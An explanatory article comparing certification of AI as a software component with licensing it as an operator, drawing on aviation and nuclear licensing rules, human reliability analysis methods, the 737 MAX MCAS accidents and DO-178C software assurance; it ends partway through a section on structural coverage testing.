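# Certifying AI as software or licensing it as an operator in safety-critical systems

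## What is the difference between certifying a component and licensing an operator?

Aircraft, nuclear power plants and cars are safety-critical systems, meaning that people can die when they fail. Public authorities let them into service through two separate procedures. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product, or part of it, meets the safety requirements set for it. Licensing applies to the person who runs the machine. The authority examines that person, requires experience, and keeps checking them for as long as they do the job. For most of the last century it was clear which procedure applied, because the operators were human. AI systems that fly, drive or treat patients are manufactured products that do a person's job, so someone has to decide how to approve them.

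In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both certifies airliners and licenses their captains, but the two procedures are very different. *To Certify or Qualify AI*, by Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, compares them on three points: the concept behind the approval, what happens when something changes, and how long the approval lasts.

To be certified, an aircraft must conform to a design that the FAA has approved and be in a condition for safe operation. Testing must cover every environment in which the aircraft might fly, on the expectation that pilots will keep it within its performance envelope (the speeds, heights and loads that the design allows). The approval holds without renewal as long as mechanics maintain the aircraft by procedures that are part of the certification. Only a major alteration requires a new approval.

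Nobody can test a pilot the way a component is tested, because the situations a pilot might meet are endless. An examiner picks a few, watches how the candidate judges them and manages the crew, and infers how the candidate would handle the rest. A mechanic can check whether a part has changed by comparing it with its drawing, but as Krueger and colleagues point out, there is no objective way to know whether a pilot has "changed" since the last test. The FAA deals with this by retesting pilots every year and when they take on a new role. Krueger and colleagues call this process for operators "qualification", which is the same thing as licensing.

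A component is any part of a machine that a designer specifies and a manufacturer reproduces, including software. An operator is whoever makes the moment-to-moment decisions in running the machine, such as a pilot, driver, reactor operator or clinician. (Aviation also uses "operator" for an airline, but here an airline is a company.) An authority taking the software route approves an AI system as a component, based on evidence about its requirements, design, development and testing. An authority taking the operator route treats the system as it would treat a person, with an examination, supervised experience, limits on use, repeated checks and approval that can be withdrawn.

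### How engineers grade a component

Certification starts from what a part has to do. A safety function is a task the machine must perform to keep people from harm, such as shutting down an overheating reactor. Its failure rate is how often it fails, either per hour of operation or per occasion when it is needed.

Most industries sort safety functions into grades, with a lower tolerable failure rate for each higher grade. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, has four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Carmakers have their own version in ISO 26262, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Aviation's design assurance levels (DALs) run the other way, from A for the most critical functions to E for the least, and the software standard DO-178C bases the required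 rigour of development on them. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the approximate failure rates across these schemes.

| Tolerable failures per hour | IEC 61508 | Same SIL, counted per use | Cars (ASIL) | Aviation (DAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | – | – | – | A |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | D | – |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | B and C | B |
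| 1 in 1,000,000 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | A | – |
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | – | C |
| 1 in 1,000 | – | – | – | D |
| More often than 1 in 1,000 | – | – | – | E |

One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. The per-use column is for functions that rarely operate. A plant may use its emergency shutdown only once a year, which leaves few operating hours to count, so engineers count uses instead. A SIL 2 shutdown may fail in up to one use in a hundred. The rates apply to the whole function, so a designer can meet a strict one with less reliable parts if the parts back each other up and fail independently.

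A component's grade depends on how bad its failure would be. Aviation engineers sort failures into five classes, from catastrophic down to no effect. Carmakers combine three judgements: how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. If a fault could kill and matters in everyday driving, the function gets grade B when drivers can easily control the car, C when they normally can, and D when control is difficult or impossible. The part is the same in all three cases and only the driver's ability to keep control changes the grade, so a component's certificate already contains an assumption about its operator. Lohn expects that automation will push some car systems up the scale, since drivers will be less available to step in.

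The rates are only a rough guide for software. Engineers can count how many valves wear out and break, but a programming error is present from release and causes harm whenever the wrong input triggers it. DO-178C warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way engineers do for random hardware failures. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Level A flight-control software has therefore gone through the most demanding development and checking that DO-178C prescribes, but has not been observed running for a billion hours. Lohn concedes that treating the levels as plain failure rates does the standards a disservice, but uses the numbers to give AI designers a sense of scale.

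### What an airline pilot has to show

An airline pilot's licence is called an airline transport pilot certificate, and US law also uses the word "certificate" for aircraft. Captains have long needed this licence. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) extended the requirement to first officers, who also need a type rating, which is a qualification for the particular model of aircraft. Part 61 of the federal aviation regulations sets the conditions. The figures below are from the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of those regulations, as of July 2026.

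A candidate must normally be at least 23, be able to read, speak, write and understand English, and be "of good moral character". The candidate must also hold a commercial pilot certificate with an instrument rating, or a military or foreign equivalent, so other examiners have already passed the candidate several times. Candidates for multiengine airliners then take a course with at least 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in a simulator. Six of the simulator hours must be in an advanced full flight simulator of a large turbine aeroplane, where the candidate practises stalls, recovery from upsets, and flying in ice, thunderstorms and gusting crosswinds. The candidate then takes a knowledge test on weather, navigation and aerodynamics, as well as human factors, judgement and working with a crew.

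The FAA's best-known requirement is 1,500 hours of flying. That total must include 500 hours of cross-country flight, 100 at night, 75 on instruments and 50 in the class of aeroplane concerned. The pilot also needs 250 hours in command, or doing the captain's job under a captain's supervision. No more than 100 hours of the total can come from simulators. Under the FAA's 2013 rule, a pilot who wants to be an airline captain also needs 1,000 hours in air carrier operations.

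A record of 1,500 hours is very little evidence of reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, *n* hours without one show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. For 1,500 hours, the limit is one failure in 500 hours, which is worse than the loosest numerical rate in the aviation column above. The hours make sense as a way to give the candidate experience of winters, night approaches and faults that no syllabus would have listed, usually with somebody more experienced within reach.

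The practical test for a multiengine aeroplane covers eight areas, from preflight preparation to postflight procedures, including stall prevention, instrument procedures and emergencies. An examiner sees one candidate on one occasion, which is what Krueger and colleagues mean by sampling.

Passing it does not end the matter. Airlines employ check pilots, experienced airmen whom the FAA approves to judge other pilots. According to the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024), they must make sure that a pilot meets the standard on a particular aircraft before leaving training, and that the pilot still meets it later, in everyday service. Captains get the closest attention:

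- A captain must have passed a proficiency check on the aircraft type within the past 12 months, and within the past six must have passed another check or completed an approved simulator course, under the federal rule in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*.
- Every 12 months the captain also flies a line check, at least one flight over a typical part of the airline's routes with a check pilot who is current on both the route and the aeroplane. CustomsMobile's *Line checks* has the text.
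- Both pilots need recent practice, three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days, under the rule in the eCFR's *Pilot qualification*.

Medical fitness is a separate requirement. Under the 2013 rule, a first officer needs at least a second-class medical certificate, the middle of the FAA's three classes.

A pilot's licence can also be limited to what the pilot has shown they can do, with the restriction written on it. Some candidates qualify for the airline certificate before they meet all the usual experience requirements. Their certificate is marked "Restricted" and limits their right to act as captain, according to J. J. Keller's copy of the rule. Under Part 61, the FAA lets people who live and train in Alaska become private pilots without the usual night training. Their certificate is marked "Night flying prohibited", and if they don't complete the night training within 12 months,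 it becomes invalid until they do.

### What a reactor operator has to show

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate the controls of American reactors. Its rules, Part 55 of the federal energy regulations, are stricter in some ways than those for pilots. The eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (July 2026 text) defines controls as the apparatus that directly affects a reactor's power level or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. Anyone who handles the controls needs a licence, except trainees acting under the direction and in the presence of a licence holder.

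The company that runs the plant puts the candidate forward, certifying that it needs another operator and that the candidate has finished its training. The candidate must have performed at least five significant control manipulations on the reactor or on a simulator of that plant. A simulator used for this purpose must match the physics of the most recent load of fuel in the core. A physician examines the candidate before the licence is issued and every two years afterward.

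The September 2021 revision of the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* describes the examination. The written paper lasts six hours and the pass mark is 80 per cent, with no rounding up. Its questions sample 14 topics, including reactor theory, emergency systems and radiation safety. The operating test has two parts, a walkthrough and a simulator test. In the walkthrough, the candidate does 15 set tasks, most of them in the control room or simulator and the others out in the plant. Some tasks have a time limit that the company has validated beforehand. In some, the usual method does not work and the candidate has to find the alternative in the plant's procedures. If the candidate asks the examiner to double-check a step, as colleagues do on shift, the examiner gives an acknowledgement whether the step is right or wrong. The operating test can also cover whether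 the candidate works properly as a member of the control-room team. A candidate who fails any part does not get a licence, and may reapply after two months, then after six, and after that at intervals of two years.

The licence covers one plant and only the controls it names. It expires after six years or when the operator leaves the company. To keep it active, the operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls alone again. Requalification is continuous, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each cycle of at most two years. Every year, operators in the standard programme rehearse a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. Every second year, they also rehearse a failure of control rods to move.

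The NRC can suspend, modify or revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, for breaking the licence's conditions, for drug use, or for any conduct it judges a hazard to safe operation. It can also do so if it later learns of anything that would have justified refusing the licence. The drug and alcohol conditions may change because the NRC proposed in June 2026 to replace its detailed fitness-for-duty requirements with performance-based ones.

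Neither licence sets a tolerable failure rate. A reactor operator can get one exam question in five wrong and still qualify, while the designers of a shutdown system had to argue about one failure in every thousand times it is called on. These figures are only loosely comparable, because an exam mark does not measure how often someone fails on the job. But the NRC does not ask individual applicants for a failure rate, which would naturally be expected for a component. A separate branch of safety engineering estimates how often people err and builds those estimates into the design of the plant.

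### An AI system in the pilot's seat

If a manufacturer trained a program to fly an airliner from gate to gate with no pilot aboard, the program's classification would depend on which of Krueger and colleagues' three headings was used.

An AI program resembles an aircraft part in how it changes and ages. Engineers can compare the installed program bit by bit with the one they tested and know for certain whether it has changed, which nobody can do with a captain. The program does not lose skill after 90 days on the ground. Unless it keeps learning in service, its approval has no obvious reason to lapse until someone changes the program or the aircraft and sensors around it. Much of Part 61 and Part 55 would not apply to a program, because they cover human matters such as eyesight and alcohol use.

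In the concept behind its approval, a learned system looks like a pilot. Lohn explains why with the example of automatic braking. In conventional software, a designer decides beforehand how the car will respond to each combination of radar reading and speed, and colleagues can review those decisions and test that the code carries them out. With a learned system, nobody makes these decisions explicitly beforehand, and the system makes them on the road, after certification. Where its designers cannot foresee the full range of situations, a tester can only choose some, watch, and infer the rest, as a flight examiner does. The program also takes over the human operator's job, on which the certification of everything else relied. The program must now keep the aircraft inside its performance envelope, and no driver or captain remains to make a fault "simply controllable".

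The legal description of a pilot's job only partly fits an AI. The federal definition that Krueger and colleagues quote defines the pilot in command as the person with "final authority and responsibility" for the safety of the flight. A program can exercise that authority, but responsibility is harder to transfer to it, and the licensing rules are written for persons throughout. Krueger and colleagues end by asking whether each AI is a tool or a teammate, and they raise a hybrid of certification and qualification only as a question.

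The terms used here for this choice come from a 2020 paper by Lohn, then at Georgetown University. The paper draws on a survey of how authorities approve aircraft, nuclear plants, cars, medicines and weapons, and includes a short section headed "Is AI Software or an Operator". Lohn writes that AI is clearly software, or perhaps electronic hardware, but that it may perform tasks people associate with operators. Operators are certified through tests, hours of experience and continual monitoring of their fitness for duty. Lohn called licensing AI as an operator a promising direction for study, but judged the software standards a better fit for the near term.

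## How did safety engineering make room for human error?

Most licences for operators were introduced after an accident. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing more than a hundred people. That summer Congress required owners to have boilers inspected and to hire experienced engineers, but no official examined the engineers, and boilers kept exploding. Under a stricter law passed in 1852, federal inspectors tested the boilers of passenger steamers with water under pressure and examined the pilots and engineers. A licence lasted a year, and inspectors could revoke it for negligence or lack of skill. The same officials now approved both the machine and the people in charge of it, using separate tests, about 75 years before anyone did so for American aircraft.

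Railway companies, by contrast, mostly examined their own crews. Alabama was an early exception. In 1887 it required locomotive engineers to pass a state board's examination, and the Supreme Court upheld the law a year later. In January 1987, Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak train, and 16 people died. Congress ordered the first nationwide scheme in 1988, and the rules followed in 1991. Even under those rules, each railway tests and certifies its own engineers through a federally approved programme.

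Early driving licences were often poor evidence that the holder could drive. Paris required a certificate of ability in 1893, but Britain set no test when it introduced licences in 1903, so a licence showed only that the holder had paid five shillings. Britain made testing compulsory in 1935.

For two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, American pilots needed no licence and nobody inspected their aircraft, according to Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*. In 1923 alone, the stunt pilots touring county fairs had 179 accidents, with 85 deaths. These pilots opposed federal licensing, but aircraft manufacturers asked for it because people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and enforcing traffic rules. The department issued its first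 aircraft type certificate in March 1927 and its first pilot's licence about a week later.

Bauranov puts the accident rate at about 100 fatal accidents per 100 million miles at the end of the 1920s, 10 in the 1930s and 1 in the 1950s. Licensing probably helped, but engines, airframes and radio navigation improved in the same years, so the figures don't show how much of the decline came from better pilots. Accident investigation also improved. After a crash in 1931 killed the football coach Knute Rockne, public grief forced the department to publish its accident reports. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report near-misses confidentially to a system run by NASA.

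People often say that authorities have been licensing operators for over a century. Whether that is true depends on the operator.

| Operator | Examination required from | Years by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboat pilots and engineers, United States | 1852 | 174 |
| Locomotive engineers, Alabama | 1887 | 139 |
| Aircraft pilots, United States | 1926 | 100 |
| Car drivers, Britain | 1935 | 91 |
| Reactor operators, United States | 1954 | 72 |
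| Locomotive engineers, whole United States | 1991 | 35 |

Examinations for American pilots reached their hundredth year only in May 2026. Engineers did not start estimating how often qualified people still make mistakes until the 1960s, long after examinations began, and nuclear regulators took up the practice in the 1970s.

### Estimating how often people err

A licence keeps out people who cannot do the job, but competent people still make mistakes. Even a well-built emergency pump is useless if a technician leaves its valve shut after maintenance. Engineers estimating how often the pump will fail therefore also need to estimate how often technicians will make that mistake. Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that makes such estimates. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion.

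The best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), came from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, building on the error analysis in a 1975 government study of reactor accidents. The analyst works through ten steps. The first four describe the system's purpose, the conditions people work in, the people themselves, and their tasks. The analyst then looks for "error-likely situations", such as two identical switches side by side. For each possible error, the analyst estimates its probability, the chance that nobody will notice or correct it, and the consequences if nobody does. The last two steps are to suggest changes to the plant and repeat the analysis with those changes in place.

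Suppose a technician forgets to reopen a valve three times in a thousand, and a later inspection misses a closed valve one time in ten. The chance that the valve is shut when the pump is needed is then 0.003 × 0.1, or 3 in 10,000. For a longer task, the analyst draws a tree with a branch for success and a branch for failure at each step, and multiplies the probabilities along each path.

The estimates for each step come from tables, which the analyst adjusts for "performance shaping factors" such as stress, training, fatigue and the layout of the controls. Swain and Guttmann had little direct evidence from reactors, so they combined plant records with simulator data, industrial and military data, laboratory experiments and expert opinion. For extreme stress they drew on studies in which the US Army had led recruits to believe that their lives were in danger. They claimed only that the probabilities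 were adequate for comparing one arrangement of equipment and procedures with another, and for "gross comparisons among plants". According to the record of the final edition, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, the handbook is also meant to help users recognise and improve designs and procedures that make errors more likely. The numbers can be quite inaccurate and still serve both purposes, because a poorly labelled switch is worse than a well-labelled one whatever the exact error rates.

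THERP is laborious, and Bell and Swain (1983) needed a separate volume, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, to explain how to carry out an analysis. Later methods are shorter. One is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British engineer J. C. Williams published in 1986. The analyst first picks the nearest of a few generic types of task. For putting a system into a new state by following a procedure, with some checking, the basic error probability is 0.003. The analyst then picks from a list of error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier, such as 11 for shortage of time. Finally, the analyst judges how much of that maximum applies. At 40 per cent, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, which is 5, and the error probability becomes 0.015. Another analyst who judged the shortage at 80 per cent would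 get 0.027 for the same task in the same plant.

American reactor analysts commonly use the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human method, SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory wrote up for the NRC in 2005. The NRC's step-by-step guide divides it into five steps:

1. Decide whether the task is diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis starts from an error probability of 0.01 and action from 0.001.
2. Rate eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how the organisation works.
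3. Multiply the starting value by the multiplier for each rating.
4. Adjust for dependence on earlier errors.
5. Apply a minimum, so that no combination of favourable ratings makes a person look almost perfect.

Suppose an operator under high stress has to close a valve and has barely enough time to do it. SPAR-H starts with a failure probability of 0.001 because the task is an action. It multiplies this by 10 because the time available is about equal to the time required, and by 2 for high stress. The result is 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02, or one failure in 50 attempts. If the time is too short for the action, the method sets the probability of failure at 1.

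Multiplying can give a probability above 1 when conditions are bad enough. Suppose the task is diagnosis, which has a base error probability of 0.01, and the displays are also poor, which adds another factor of 10. The combined multiplier is now 200, and 0.01 × 200 is 2. SPAR-H corrects for this when three or more factors are unfavourable. Here it divides 2 by 0.01 × (200 − 1) + 1, which gives 0.67.

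The multipliers are less exact than they look. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the main report on the method does not clearly explain where they came from. Most of them trace back to THERP, so agreement between SPAR-H and THERP about a task is weak evidence that either is right.

### Why a second person helps less than expected

An obvious remedy for an error rate of one in 50 is to have a colleague check the valve. If the colleague also fails one time in 50, and the two failures are independent, both will fail one time in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004).

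But two people in the same control room are rarely that independent. They learned from the same instructor and read the same gauge, and the second expects the first to have done the job properly. Swain and Guttmann called this dependence and treated it as a scale from zero, where the first person's failure doesn't affect the second's chance of failing, to complete, where the second always fails if the first has. Analysts choose one of five levels based on how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in time and place.

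Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026) list all five in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, where *k* is the failure probability of the second task considered alone. The last two columns below apply the formulas to the valve, with *k* = 0.02 for both people.

| Dependence | Formula | Second fails if first has failed | Both fail |
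|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.069 | 0.0014 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.16 | 0.0032 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

Even low dependence makes a joint failure about three and a half times as likely as multiplying the two error rates would suggest. Under high dependence, the checker only halves the error rate. The example is simplified, because checking a valve is a different task from operating it, and people are often worse at checking. In THERP, a routine check against written instructions misses about one error in ten. At that rate, the probability of both people failing would be 0.002.

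Yang and Park point out that all five formulas are one formula with different weights. The chance that the second task fails is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence: 5 per cent for low, 14.3 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high. Improving the second person therefore reduces errors only up to a point. Even a checker who never made an independent mistake (*k* = 0) would miss 5 per cent of the first person's errors under low dependence. This means a checker can cut the error rate by at most a factor of 20 under low dependence, 7 under moderate and 2 under high. To do better, the designer has to make the two people less alike in what they see and when they see it, for example by giving the checker a separate instrument.

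Yang and Park report that Swain and Guttmann assigned the weights without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure dependence, using error records from student operators who were raising a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent power. For pairs of actions in the procedure, they counted how often the first action failed and how often both did, then solved the formula for *a*. In the eight pairs they listed, *a* ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, far above the 5 per cent that analysts assume for low dependence.

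There are reasons not to use those values directly in a safety analysis. Each listed value comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and a pair with no joint failures would have had a value of zero. Yang and Park also took *k* from SPAR-H's nominal 0.001 instead of measuring it, although students probably err more often than that. And the data concern successive actions by the same operator, which may depend on each other more than two people's actions do. Still, the data support the suspicion that a weight of 5 per cent can be too low. In Yang and Park's regression, dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display, which fits the advice to give a checker a separate instrument.

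The same problem is worse when an accident requires more mistakes. If it takes five mistakes by five people, an analyst who treats them as unrelated can multiply five small probabilities and conclude that the accident will never happen. NRC guidance for reactor studies therefore suggests a minimum of about one in 100,000 for the combined probability of human errors in one accident sequence. Analysts disagree about what the minimum should be because there is so little data on probabilities that low. The suggested figure is far higher than the one in a billion per flight hour that aviation associates with its most critical functions.

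### Giving people limited credit

Designers do not need to know exactly how often people make errors if they build the machine to prevent those errors or limit their harm. An interlock physically prevents an action when conditions make it dangerous. On many airliners, for instance, a lock stops the pilots from raising the landing-gear lever while the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. Trains have long had a handle or pedal that applies the brakes when the driver releases it.

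Alarms are weaker safeguards because someone still has to notice them, understand them and act. Swain and Guttmann treated a single alarm separately from several at once, and one operator separately from two. A lone alarm in a quiet control room is hard to miss, but when a pipe breaks, dozens may sound within a minute, which makes the important one harder to pick out.

Analysts of chemical plants usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten, so they credit the response with reducing risk by a factor of ten. To claim even this much, the company generally has to show that the alarm is independent of the original fault, that the operator has a written response and training in it, and that there is enough time to respond. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the SIL standard, also caps the credit at ten for protection that relies on the plant's ordinary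 control system, which carries many of the alarms.

Suppose a vessel would overpressurise once in ten years if nobody intervened, and the company will tolerate a rupture once in 10,000 years. The company needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. The operator and the alarm provide a factor of ten, so equipment has to provide the remaining factor of 100. An automatic shutdown would do this if it failed no more than once in a hundred demands, the limit for SIL 2. If an analyst used SPAR-H and estimated the operator's probability of failure at 0.02, the company could justify a factor of 50 for the operator, but it would normally still claim only ten, to allow for whatever the analysis left out.

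Reactor designers also limit how soon they rely on people. German designers have long followed a thirty-minute rule, which requires automatic systems to control an accident for the first half-hour without any operator action. Operators may act sooner, but designers can't count on those actions in the safety analysis. The reason is that people are more likely to make errors when time is short. In SPAR-H, available time has the widest range of multipliers of any factor. The error probability is multiplied by 10 when there is barely enough time to act and by 0.1 when there is five times the required time, so the extra time alone reduces the estimated error probability by a factor of 100.

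Two-pilot crews are another safeguard with a limit. Airlines separate the pilots' work as far as they can, with one flying while the other monitors, and each has their own flight instruments. This makes them less likely to make the same mistake, but both still hear the same alarms and feel the same aircraft movements, and in an emergency both may settle on the same wrong explanation.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

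Aviation normally gives pilots much less than thirty minutes, and the Boeing 737 MAX allowed them a few seconds. A new piece of software on the aircraft, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It took that angle from one sensor at a time. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

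Boeing's safety assessment covered this failure and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an uncommanded movement of the tail, pull back on the control column, use the trim switches to restore balance and, if necessary, cut off electrical power to the tail's motor. Investigators for the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had allowed about four seconds for the response. They also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

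The assumption mattered because aviation grades a failure by its consequences after the crew has responded. Boeing assumed a prompt response and so rated the failure "major" in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic. American rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one. Boeing's assumption about the pilots therefore made it acceptable to rely on one sensor.

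On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings from take-off. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. That crew did cut off power to the tail's motor, as Boeing's procedure directed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand.

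In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing, in testing its assumptions about pilots' responses, had simulated the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. That fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to pick out the fatal problem from several others that had started earlier. A month later, the Indonesian investigation committee concluded in its final report that Boeing's assumptions were wrong even though they were consistent with industry guidelines, and that they had led Boeing to consider a single sensor acceptable. This is more serious than a breach of the guidelines would have been, because other manufacturers were using the same ones.

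Human reliability analysis would at least have raised the question of whether pilots could diagnose the fault. Rating the diagnosis in SPAR-H with barely adequate time (×10), extreme stress (×5) and misleading indications (×50) gives an error probability of 0.96 after the correction for multiple factors. But such ratings are easy to choose in hindsight, and SPAR-H is a method for nuclear reactors. A different crew had also handled the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before the Lion Air crash. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut off the electric trim and landed safely.

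Boeing's repair of MCAS mostly reduced the demands on pilots. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and can never command more than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### The accidents that people prevent

Accident statistics leave out the pilots who landed the faulty Lion Air aircraft, because their flight did not end in an accident. Researchers at NASA's Langley centre think this is a general problem. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, observes that aviation collects large volumes of data on the failures and errors behind accidents and incidents. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* explains that these data can mislead because accidents are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of flights. Analysts implicate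 human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents, and people have used that figure to argue for a much smaller human role, or none. But without data on what pilots do when flights end normally, nobody can say how many more accidents there would be without them.

*The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), published by the pilots' union ALPA, roughly estimates how often pilots keep flights safe, which is missing from accident figures. It uses records from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and write down what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. Judging by these records, pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. Worldwide, jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident from 2007 to 2016, so pilots managed a malfunction on about 125,800 flights for each accident. If human error contributes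 to 80 per cent of accidents, there were 125,800 / 0.8, or just over 157,000, such flights for each accident involving human error. ALPA concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every such accident.

ALPA's figures don't fully support its conclusion. Many malfunctions are minor, and an aircraft with a failed cabin fan would probably have arrived anyway. An automatic system might have handled some of the others. The comparison is also uneven, because it counts pilots' good work on every flight but their mistakes only on flights that ended in accidents. The same observers record crews making errors, mostly harmless ones, on normal flights. ALPA also has an interest in the result, since more automation would replace its members.

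The figure of 125,800 is more useful as a measure of the work a replacement would have to do. If an automatic system mishandled one malfunction in 10,000, and every mishandled malfunction caused an accident, there would be 12 to 13 such accidents for every one that happens now. The true number would be lower, perhaps much lower, because so many malfunctions are harmless. Researchers would need to know what would have happened on each flight without intervention to work out how much lower, and audits do not record that.

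Detailed case studies can get closer to an answer for individual flights. An FAA-sponsored study examined 20 confidential incident reports and five accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302. In the other three accidents, everyone aboard survived. US Airways 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines, and Qantas 32 returned to Singapore in 2010 after an engine burst and damaged dozens of systems. Qantas 72 most resembles the 737 MAX crashes. In 2008, false angle readings led its flight computers to pitch the nose down twice, injuring more than a hundred people, but the pilots regained control and landed. They were at 37,000 feet when it started, while the Lion Air crew never got much above 5,000. A success rate can't be derived from five famous flights, but they suggest that pilots' ability to recover depends heavily on how much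 time and height they have after a failure.

The methods described earlier do give people some credit for correcting failures. THERP has a step for errors that someone notices and corrects, and a chemical plant can claim its factor of ten for an operator's response to an alarm. In both cases, though, the analyst must first list the failure. No procedure covered the combination of faults on Qantas 32, and the crew worked out for themselves which systems they could still use. Holbrook (2020) calls the neglect of such contributions a significant and largely unrecognised risk in decisions about safety management and design. He proposes making more use of data that airlines and agencies have already collected or could easily obtain, but acknowledges that behaviour that produces safety is hard to record and analyse.

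If designers gave pilots more credit and then assumed that a resourceful crew could cope with anything, they would repeat the mistake made with the 737 MAX. In *Challenge of Unfailing Safety*, DeCleene (2024), a senior FAA certification official, describes people as curious and creative but also fallible. DeCleene adds that designing for rare failures makes aircraft more complex, which makes it harder for people to intervene. Advanced tools can manage the complexity, but they also leave people with less experience. The pilots of US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32 had decades of experience, much of it in less automated aircraft, and their successors may not recover as well from the same faults.

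## What does certification as software demand, and where does machine learning not fit?

Most airborne software has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard that American and European industry committees published jointly in 2011 and that authorities in both regions accept. It largely lets developers choose their programming language and tools, but they have to produce evidence for each objective it lists. Level A has 71 objectives, B has 69, C has 62, D has 26 and E has none.

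Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on top of the wings that rise after touchdown and press the aircraft onto its wheels. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could crash, so their software must meet a strict software level. Engineers begin with a high-level requirement that spoilers armed by the pilots must extend when the landing gear is carrying the aircraft's weight or the wheels are spinning. They then write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without asking further questions. These state which sensors to read, how much weight counts, and how fast the wheels must turn.

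The developer records trace links that connect each piece of code to a low-level requirement and each low-level requirement to a high-level one. Engineers can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Reviewers check the requirements, design and code against each other. Testers then write tests from the requirements rather than the code, and include abnormal cases such as a sensor that sends an impossible value.

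Finally, the developer measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition inside a decision can change that decision's result by itself. Four tests are enough to show this for the spoiler decision, which has three conditions.

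| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilots armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B for this decision, even though the wheels never spin in either. Trying every combination would take eight tests instead of four. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions, and a decision with ten needs at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

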